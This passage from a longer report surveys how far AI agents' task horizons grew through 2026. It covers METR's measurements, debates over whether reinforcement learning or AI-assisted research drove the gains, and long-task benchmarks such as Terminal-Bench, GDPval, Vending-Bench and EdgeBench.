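In August 2025 the longest measured horizon was about three and a half hours, using GPT-5's revised figure on TH1.1. Six months later it was about 12 hours on the same tasks, roughly 3.4 times as long, though the GPT-5 figure predates the March correction and the intervals for both models are wide. The tasks that an agent had an even chance of completing went from about half a working day long to about a day and a half.

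The evidence on how people used agents is weaker, and much of it comes from the companies that sell them. In November 2025, OpenAI said that 95% of its engineers used Codex every week and that those engineers were submitting about 70% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) than before they adopted it. The number of pull requests does not measure useful work, because an engineer with an agent may split the same work into more of them. OpenAI's staff also had early access to the models and strong reasons to use them. Still, the figures suggest that agents had become a routine tool in at least one large software company.

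The checkpoints and memory tools that Anthropic released with Sonnet 4.5 make most sense for sessions that nobody watches closely, since a user who comes back later may want to undo several hours of work. Anthropic also opened the software behind Claude Code to other developers, including its methods for managing an agent's permissions and coordinating subagents. OpenAI told customers to review an agent's work before deploying it, and to treat Codex's code reviews as an addition to human ones. Programmers were moving from approving each edit towards setting a task and checking the result, although it is hard to tell from the companies' announcements how far this had gone outside the AI companies themselves.

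By early 2026, people were publicly discussing the week-long and month-long projects that Cotra described. These projects showed that people had begun to give agents entire programs to build, well beyond the range METR could test, though none was a timed task with a known failure rate.

### Running out of long tasks

METR had expected this problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR could not keep using them as models improved. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The timing suggests that the new model's estimate was near or beyond that limit. Mythos was the last model added to the plot before METR introduced its next task set.

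A benchmark is saturated when the best models pass nearly every task in it, but time horizons become hard to measure precisely before then, once a model's success curve crosses 50% near the length of the longest available tasks. The curve for Opus 4.6 is so flat that raising its horizon from 12 hours to 24 would raise its predicted success rate only from 56% to 66% on an 8-hour task, and from 37% to 47% on a 30-hour task. Across the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, that is about three extra successes. Three faulty tasks, or three that happen to suit one model, could produce the same change.

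Estimates at this level also depend on the shape of the curve. If a model passes most of the long tasks, METR has few failures there to locate the 50% point, and easier tasks influence the result through the slope. Slightly better or worse performance on hour-long tasks can then shift the horizon.

METR's coverage also became less complete. In August 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. For pre-release assessments, METR relied on a few hard tasks and on what the company told it. That September, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten business days of access. One task was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

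Later that month METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it "a substantial step above" the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this judgment mainly on the speedrun and on information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit the summaries of both evaluations, and METR approved the final text. Such a comparison can show that one model is better than another, but it doesn't give a time horizon in hours that could be placed on the trend line.

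### The November 2026 results

METR published its next time horizons on 20 November 2026, using a new task set called TH2. According to Newsroom America, TH2 includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite.

Most of the human times in TH2 are estimates, which METR acknowledges as a limitation, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 had an expert's estimate because timed results were unobtainable or deemed invalid, for example when too few people had succeeded. Kinniment and colleagues explain in an appendix how they estimated difficulty and timed people.

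The cost of expert time alone would push METR in this direction. In TH1.1, METR typically had about four expert attempts per task. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, so 31 such tasks would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person. About half of the attempts at METR's earlier, shorter tasks failed, so many of those hours would yield no completion time. Estimates cost much less, but the accuracy of a horizon based on them depends on the judgement of the people who make them.

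Faisal cites reporting by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks on TH2 that take a person about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. Faisal doesn't give an exact horizon or the success rate it assumes. If it is METR's usual 50% horizon, GPT-6 Astra would fail about half the time on tasks of that length and could reliably finish only much shorter ones.

The doubling time was 3.6 months (about 110 days), or tenfold growth per year. This is nearly the same as the TH1 trend since 2024 and falls between the two TH1.1 trends. It does not yet show the slowdown expected in the LessWrong post for 2026 or 2027. It also does not support the journal's accelerating curve, on which the doubling time was already about 77 days in February and still shrinking.

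The forecasts from the start of the year refer to TH1.1, so they should be compared with this result cautiously. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Extrapolating one year from that point gives about 19 hours on the trend since 2019, 37 hours on the TH1.1 trend since 2023, and 93 hours on the TH1.1 trend since 2024. The reported work week is closest to the 37-hour figure. It is also near the top of Cotra's January range and below the journal's forecast of 60 hours by July. This comparison is not enough to determine which trend was right, because the extrapolations all start from a single estimate with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes, and tasks of the same length may be harder in one task set than in the other.

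Errors in estimated task times could also distort the growth rate. If METR's times for one-day tasks were correct but its estimates for week-long tasks were 50% too high, a threefold increase in the horizon would look like a 4.5-fold increase. An error that affected all tasks by the same percentage would leave the doubling time unchanged.

ErnestScribbler varied the assumptions about human times in METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while individual horizons changed far more. This is reassuring about the trend, but the reanalysis could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks. If METR did, the longest tasks would seem too short relative to the others, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

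## How much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning probably accounts for a large part of the gains on tasks that a program can check, but nobody outside the AI companies can say what percentage. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the longest horizon METR measured grew about 3.4 times. In the same period, the companies improved their pretraining and scaffolds, let models write more tokens per task, and used AI more in their own research. A single release often included several of these changes.

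### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| More compute for reinforcement learning | Large gains where a program can check the result and smaller ones elsewhere. A model improves with further training even if its pretraining stays the same. |
| Better pretrained models | Gains across most subjects. Newer models predict text better before any reinforcement learning. |
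| More tokens per task | The gains shrink when old and new models get the same token budget. |
| Better scaffolds | Old models catch up when they run in the new scaffold. |
| AI help with AI research | Progress speeds up by more than the growth in compute and staff can explain. |

These explanations overlap. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason for longer, in which case the extra tokens are part of how training improves performance. AI can also help with research before training begins. If an agent builds better training environments, the resulting gain comes from both AI assistance and reinforcement learning.

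Scaffolds seem the least likely main cause of the improvement. When METR moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 to new evaluation software, the model's horizon rose by about a third, which was within the margin of error. A change of that size would explain only a small part of a 3.4-fold rise, although a result from one model is weak evidence.

### Models with nearly the same pretraining

The closest thing to a public controlled comparison comes from a debate about safety limits. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed using it to set common limits for AI companies. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Two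 models with the same loss should therefore differ mainly in what their developers did after pretraining.

Kaplan compared loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
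| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and GPT-4o have nearly equal loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on Epoch AI's own index. GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining but no training in long reasoning, scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o and 12 points lower than o3. Better pretraining and post-training both helped, and post-training helped more in this comparison. The effect is smaller for Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss and score 130, 133 and 140.

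The comparison is a weak test of reinforcement learning because o1 and o3 write long chains of reasoning before they answer and GPT-4o does not, so the 15.5 points include the effect of extra tokens. Equal loss also doesn't prove that two models started from the same weights, and developers do other things after pretraining, such as training on worked examples. All seven models came out before the releases of late 2025. Kaplan's charts show loss continuing to fall at both companies, so better pretraining may also have contributed to the later models.

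### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

If companies began scaling up reinforcement learning in 2024, progress should have sped up around then, especially on checkable tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speedup in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1, and two indexes that Epoch AI built. One index combines several mathematics benchmarks. The other is based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools.

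To put mathematics questions of very different difficulty on one scale, Epoch AI used item response theory in its usual form, estimating each question's difficulty from the models' answers. The chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$p_{ij}=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's method. If $a_j$ is 1 and the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73%.

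Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, predicted scores over the next six months and recorded the error, then added the next data point and repeated the process. It also checked whether leaving out individual models or blocks of data changed which curve did best, and it tried four ways of choosing the models. The main conclusions held each time.

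Progress sped up on three of the four measures, all except WeirdML. Across those three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On METR's measure, that faster rate would cut the doubling time to between a half and a third of its earlier length. Several other accelerating curves predicted each measure about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

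Reinforcement learning and greater token use explain the timing of the improvement equally well. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months of each other.

The subject matter also fits reinforcement learning as the cause, since the three measures that sped up draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers. However, a company that concentrates on programming could produce the same pattern by gathering more code for pretraining and building better scaffolds for programmers. A comparison with work that is hard to check would be more telling, but Epoch AI had no measure of such work that covered enough generations of models, so its results can't show that models improved more slowly at it.

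WeirdML is an awkward case because a program can check its answers too. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's restrictions differ from the conditions companies have trained their models for. If so, reinforcement learning improves performance under particular working conditions more than it improves programming in general. But the data include only about a year of models from before the change, which is too little to rely on.

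### How much compute went into reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence for this explanation would be a record of how much each company spent on reinforcement learning and how much its models improved as a result. Few companies besides DeepSeek have published even their spending, which DeepSeek put at more than 10% of pretraining cost. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor trained its coding model Composer 1.5 with 20 times as much reinforcement learning as before on the same pretrained model, which took more compute than the pretraining had.

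Digital Applied concludes that the leading AI companies have made the same shift. Cursor's ratio is a poor guide to those companies because it depends on the size of the model Cursor started from. Digital Applied also credits post-training for the rise on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 87.6% for Opus 4.7, but the two may have been built on different pretrained models.

Kourabi and Patel (2026), industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that major gains were coming from more compute for reinforcement learning, and that the labs were focusing on scaling it up. This is evidence of what the labs were trying to do, but it doesn't give the size of the effect. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, says that Anthropic has thousands of training environments, but we can't tell from that number how much compute Anthropic used in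 them.

Even a published share would need care, because calculations and money give different answers. Epoch AI estimates the cost of a training run with the formula

$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed}\times\text{utilisation}\times 3600}\times\text{price per chip-hour}$$

where the peak speed is in operations per second and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. Epoch AI assumes 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating text. At the midpoints of 25% and 12.5%, a trillion trillion operations on Nvidia's H800 chip take about 1.1 million chip-hours in pretraining and 2.2 million in reinforcement learning. A company could report that reinforcement learning was a third of its pretraining in operations and two thirds in cost, and both figures would be correct.

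### The slowdown that forecasters expected

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated that progress that year was about 50% faster than the historical rate. He had not seen a very large jump from scaling up reinforcement learning. The data were also consistent with a one-time gain when o3 came out, followed by a return to roughly the old pace. He suspected that GPT-5's pretrained model was not much better than earlier ones, and took this as a sign that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. But he also thought reinforcement learning might bring diminishing returns if the pretrained model stayed the same.

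A reader objected that GPT-5 might be a misleading case because OpenAI may have designed it to match competitors at the lowest running cost. If so, its performance would be weak evidence of what a larger training budget could achieve.

Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on TH1.1, that rate gives roughly 7.5 hours by February 2026 and 23 hours by November. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February was about 12 hours, and press reports put the best models in November at around 40 hours on TH2. The interval for Opus 4.6 includes his February figure, and the November result comes from a different task set. But both results are above his forecast, and METR's latest doubling time is about 110 days, so his forecast was probably too slow. It is harder to tell whether he was also wrong about reinforcement learning,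 because any of the other causes could have produced the faster growth.

Early in 2026 some forecasters argued that the fast growth could not last, because each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds more to the total than the one before. If a company uses 99 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning, raising the 1 to 10 increases the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase, to 100, raises the total from 109 to 199, and the one after that raises it to 1,099, which requires several times as many chips. On this view, once reinforcement learning took a sizable share of total compute, in 2026 or 2027, horizons would return to doubling about every seven months.

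Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, gives a reason to expect reinforcement learning to reach its limit soon. Using benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models, he estimates that a company needs about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much compute on each answer. For a company that already spends 10% of its pretraining cost on reinforcement learning, a 10,000-fold increase would cost as much as 1,000 pretraining runs. Ord expects most further gains to come from longer reasoning, which makes every use of the model more expensive.

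A reply published by Epoch AI agrees that if a model can already solve a task by reasoning for longer, paying for the extra tokens is often cheaper than more training. But it argues that reinforcement learning can also enable a model to do tasks that no amount of extra reasoning would solve. It adds that the data behind Ord's estimate are limited and that training has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. A company that gets twice as much out of the same compute can keep improving its models without giving reinforcement learning a larger share of that compute.

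The slowdown had not appeared in METR's results by November 2026, but the forecast runs through 2027, and a trend fitted across many models is slow to show a change among the newest ones. The forecast also depends on how companies divide their compute, which outsiders can't check. Even if the returns to reinforcement learning have started to shrink, something else may have offset the decline.

### AI help with research at Anthropic

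AI itself is the most likely candidate. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

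The main public evidence is AECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests this difference may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

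Part of the acceleration is visible only in Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance would account for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. That would be about 38% of the progress at the new pace, in addition to whatever AI already contributed at the old pace.

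This leaves the role of reinforcement learning open. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which counts against the simplest explanation, that Anthropic bought more training of every kind. Anthropic could still have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or got more from the same amount. If Claude helped build the environments or find faults in the training code, that help would have improved the model through reinforcement learning. The remaining 20% therefore doesn't measure what reinforcement learning contributed.

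METR thought that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. AI assistance therefore explains the progress of 2026 better than it explains GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or Claude Opus 4.5, whose developers had weaker models to help them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training models, but researchers also need compute for experiments, and Tadepalli argues that a company whose staff become more productive has every reason to buy more of it. He uses a model in which

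$$\text{software progress}\propto L^{0.55}C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is compute for research. If $C$ stays fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If $C$ rises in step with $L$, doubling both is enough, and the extra compute shares the credit. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half on this basis. His argument rests on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, so figures on its experiments could confirm or sink it.

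Estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers vary just as widely. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that doubling overall progress through better software alone would require finding software improvements two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally and compute stays fixed, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Kwa (2026), also at METR, starts from an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic merges each day and infers only that the speed-up is more than twofold. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

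Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers. Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of what its staff saw, which included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning and the training compute in each domain. Someone would need these figures to separate the causes at one company. METR's staff also disagreed with Anthropic's public wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2, but that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

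### An experiment that would separate the causes

A company could answer much of the question using its saved models. It would take an older and a newer pretrained model and give copies of each no reinforcement learning, a standard amount, or 10 or 100 times that amount. It would then test every copy in both old and new scaffolds, with the same token budgets, on long tasks left out of training. Some of these tasks should need expert judges, to show whether the gains extend beyond work that a program can check. The company would also have to repeat some training runs, because luck can make one run better than another.

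The results might still not give reinforcement learning a single share of the credit. Suppose the success rates on long tasks came out like this:

| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Older pretrained model | 10% | 20% |
| Newer pretrained model | 20% | 50% |

In this invented example, the total gain is 40 points, from 10% to 50%. Reinforcement learning adds 10 points to the older model, a quarter of the total, and 30 points to the newer model, three quarters of the total. Both fractions are correct because better pretraining makes reinforcement learning more effective here, so the whole table would be more useful than either fraction alone.

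Measuring how much AI helps with research requires a different experiment. The company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with and without AI agents, give both the same compute for experiments, and compare how much each team's work improved a model. It would have to accept slower work from the teams without agents for months, which a company in a close race is unlikely to do.

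The open recipes fill in a small part of the table, with gains from reinforcement learning of about 2 to 18 points on SWE-bench Verified, mostly for small models. At the frontier, a limited version of the table would need only two new training runs. One would apply the October 2025 recipe to the latest pretrained model, and the other would apply the latest recipe to the October 2025 pretrained model. The company has already released the other two combinations as products.

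## Other benchmarks of sustained work

A time horizon is based on whether each run passes or fails and how long the task takes a human. Other benchmarks measure how the work improves from hour to hour, or whether an agent running a business for a simulated year remembers orders it placed months earlier, which a time horizon does not show. Different organisations built these benchmarks from different tasks, so they also show whether the progress in METR's results appears elsewhere.

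### SWE-bench Verified

In 2025, the main score reported for a programming model was usually its score on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's 500 issues come from open-source Python projects, and an engineer could fix most of them in under an hour.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 77.9% of the issues in November 2025. By June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% and Claude Mythos Preview 93.9%, a difference of five or six issues.

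*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the same life cycle in MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores level off at around 93%, and frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. On SWE-bench Verified, a score of 95% leaves only 25 unsolved issues, and any with faulty tests can't measure a model's ability. SWE-bench Verified is still useful as a minimum standard for programming agents, but it no longer distinguishes between the best ones.

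### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work on the command line, such as compiling programs, training models and configuring systems. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as consisting of a written instruction, an isolated computer, tests and a reference solution that shows the task is possible. Version 2.0, released in November 2025, had 89 tasks.

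In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 58.1% on Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro 54.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 42.8%. OpenAI ran its model in its own scaffold, Codex, which may account for some of its lead. On version 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold, a larger gap than the 3.9 points between OpenAI's and Google's models in November.

By mid-2026 the top scores on version 2.1 had bunched together too. The Terminal-Bench team released version 3.0 in July, with 74 harder tasks whose results include engineering drawings, musical scores and formal proofs. Version 4.0 followed in August with 66 tasks. The same models spread out much more on the new versions:

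| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

The first and last of these models are nine points apart on version 2.1 and 32 points apart on version 4.0. On the older version alone, the models would look nearly interchangeable.

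Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench are not comparable. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave every task a limit of eight hours. Fable 5's score rose from 33.8% to 44.5%. Removing the eight tasks could have raised it to only about 38%, even if Fable 5 had failed all of them. The rest of the rise must come from the fixes, the extra time and computing resources, a different setting or chance.

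Frontier models now rarely or never reach the eight-hour limit, so lack of time explains few of their remaining failures. Using more tokens doesn't guarantee success either. On version 4.0, Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 5, but solved 12.4% of the tasks, while Opus 5 solved 53.9%.

Scores on the fixed set of tasks in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* have risen quickly. On its leaderboard, Fable 5, released in June 2026, solved 44.5% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, solved 64.8%. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro highest at 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a descendant of an open-weight model, is therefore within about three points of the other two, which are closed models. That gap is close to the margin of error for a single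 model.

Terminal-Bench also shows how much a run costs. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both solved 58.2% of version 4.0, but the full run cost about $3,300 for Astra and $600 for Sol. A customer choosing between them couldn't learn this from a time horizon. However, a Terminal-Bench score doesn't show how long the solved tasks would take a person.

Developers can also make existing tasks harder instead of writing new ones. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) did this with Terminal-Bench 2.1, and success rates dropped by 42 to 47 percentage points. *The Agent Board* (2026) lists a separate benchmark of 46 long terminal tasks that gives partial credit. Runs on it average 89 minutes and 9.8 million tokens.

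### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, tests professional work that a program cannot easily grade. Each task comes from one of 44 occupations. The model gets a request and reference files like those a professional would receive, and returns a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. An expert in the occupation compares it with a professional's version without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

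At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 led with just under 48%. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 that December. These percentages measure experts' preferences, and an expert may prefer the better of two flawed reports, so a score of 71% does not mean that 71% of the products were good enough to use.

GDPval tasks took the professionals about seven hours on average, but a model can answer a request in one short run, so the tasks require little persistence from it. The model also gets the relevant files at the start, and no client changes the brief. A high score is evidence that a model can produce a good document, but much weaker evidence that it could manage a week-long assignment.

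A benchmark's results also depend on which occupations it covers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object that GDPval selects fields by their share of the economy, even though AI's effects are very uneven. Their benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design and biology, where they expect customers to pay for the strongest models. That makes sense for tracking the frontier, but it makes the results less informative about the economy as a whole.

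### Vending-Bench

Agents can also fail at long tasks even when every step is easy. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) isolates this problem by having an agent run a simulated vending machine. The agent has to order stock, set prices and keep enough money to continue. Each day's work is easy, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens, and an order affects the business weeks later.

The agents' performance often declined over time. Some forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, then drifted into irrelevant activity and rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so a larger window would not necessarily have prevented them.

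The successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and starts the agent with $500. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with about $3,800 and GPT-5.1 with about $1,500. In a related test, the Arena, several agents compete against each other, each running one vending machine.

The money an agent ends up with is easy to count but hard to interpret. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent that charges too little all year is consistent, but it may still end up with less money than one that prices well and then forgets its suppliers in October. To measure coherence, researchers have to check whether the agent's decisions get worse over the year.

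### EdgeBench: 12 hours with feedback

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which ByteDance released in July 2026, measures how much an agent improves while it works. It has 134 tasks, and an agent can work on each for at least 12 hours. The tasks come from science and machine learning, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. On the tasks where the team recorded human effort, experts needed an average of 57.2 hours and as many as 320.

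The agent works on an isolated computer, where it can run its own tests. To get an official result, it can submit its work at any time to a second computer, which holds the hidden tests and returns a score, an error report or comments. The second computer also scores the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result, so the researchers can follow progress between submissions. If the agent tries to stop early, the scaffold prompts it to continue.

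In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested five models three times on every task. These runs would take about 24,000 hours if each lasted the full 12 hours, and longer runs and further experiments bring the total to roughly 38,000 hours. The table gives each model's average best score so far, out of 100.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
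| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Every model's score kept rising with time, but using a better model raised scores more than adding hours did. Opus 4.8 scored about as much in two hours as GPT-5.4 did in 12. GPT-5.4 also had more service interruptions, especially after the sixth hour, which may have lowered its later scores.

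EdgeBench gives partial credit on scales that differ from task to task, and half the points need not represent half the work or match an expert's result. Opus 4.8's score of 51 on tasks that take experts 57 hours therefore does not mean that it has a 57-hour time horizon.

### The log-sigmoid curve

Averaged over all the tasks, each model's score follows a simple curve:

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

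Here $t$ is the agent's run time and $S(t)$ is its average best score so far. $S_{\max}$ is the level the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which it reaches half that level, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers call the curve log-sigmoid because it is S-shaped when the time axis is logarithmic.

A curve with a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 48 minutes and a $\beta$ of 0.97 fits every Opus 4.8 score in the table to within 0.3 points. The curve is steep only in the first few hours. It predicts that a 24-hour run would reach about 53 points, less than two points more than a 12-hour run.

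The EdgeBench curve shows how the score on a fixed set of tasks rises as the agent works longer. METR's success curve has the same mathematical form, but it shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer.

Zhu and colleagues explain the shape with a model in which a task consists of many small parts, each worth some points. A solved part makes others easier to solve, as a working program makes it easier to find the next bug. Let $x$ be the share of the attainable score that the agent has earned. If progress depends both on how much it has solved and on how much is left, then

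$$\frac{dx}{d\log t}=\beta\,x(1-x)$$

Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again when little remains. The logarithm comes from an assumption about difficulty. If each further level of difficulty requires, say, 10 times as much searching, an agent that works at a steady pace reaches one new level after one hour, another after 10 and another after 100. Solving the equation gives

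$$\frac{x}{1-x}=\left(\frac{t}{t_{\text{mid}}}\right)^{\beta}$$

and multiplying $x$ by $S_{\max}$ gives the curve above. With a $\beta$ of 1, doubling the run time doubles the ratio of points earned to points still attainable.

The log-sigmoid curve fits very closely, with an average $R^2$ of 0.998, meaning that it accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the averaged scores over time. The fit also held for runs of 28 and 72 hours on smaller sets of tasks. But a best-so-far score can never fall, and averaging over 134 tasks removes most irregularities, so a flexible curve with three adjustable numbers should fit well. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, against 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. These differences are too small to confirm the theory, which also assumes that tasks have similar midpoints and speeds.

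In a harder test, the researchers used only the first 6.5 hours to forecast each model's scores up to 12 hours, with a typical error below one point. Such forecasts are useful for planning experiments, but Opus 4.8 gained only about three points between hours six and 12, so a large error was unlikely.

The ceiling comes from the fitted curve and is not a limit on what the model can ever do. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) let a second agent revise the scaffold during runs on EdgeBench's games, which raised average scores by 13.3% for Opus 4.8 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4. *Avalon-M1* (2026) fitted the same type of curve to 784 new runs and found that the best team of agents overtook a single agent after about 0.4 hours, though the final differences were small.

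### Learning during a task

During an EdgeBench run, the agent accumulates test results, working code and notes on failed ideas in its context and files. The researchers call this learning, although the model's weights do not change.

An agent that submits at random will eventually raise its best score by luck, so Zhu and colleagues tested whether Opus 4.8 made use of its earlier work. They gave it the same 12 hours on 17 tasks in two ways. It either worked continuously or made six separate two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and kept the best result. The continuous runs scored 43.0 and the separate attempts 36.1. Since both had the same total time, the 6.9-point gap is good evidence that the agent made use of earlier work.

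Keeping more of that work in context also helped. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 with a million-token window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours than a version limited to a 200,000-token window, and 4.4 points higher after 12 hours. Both versions could save notes and files, but these evidently did not replace everything that compaction removed.

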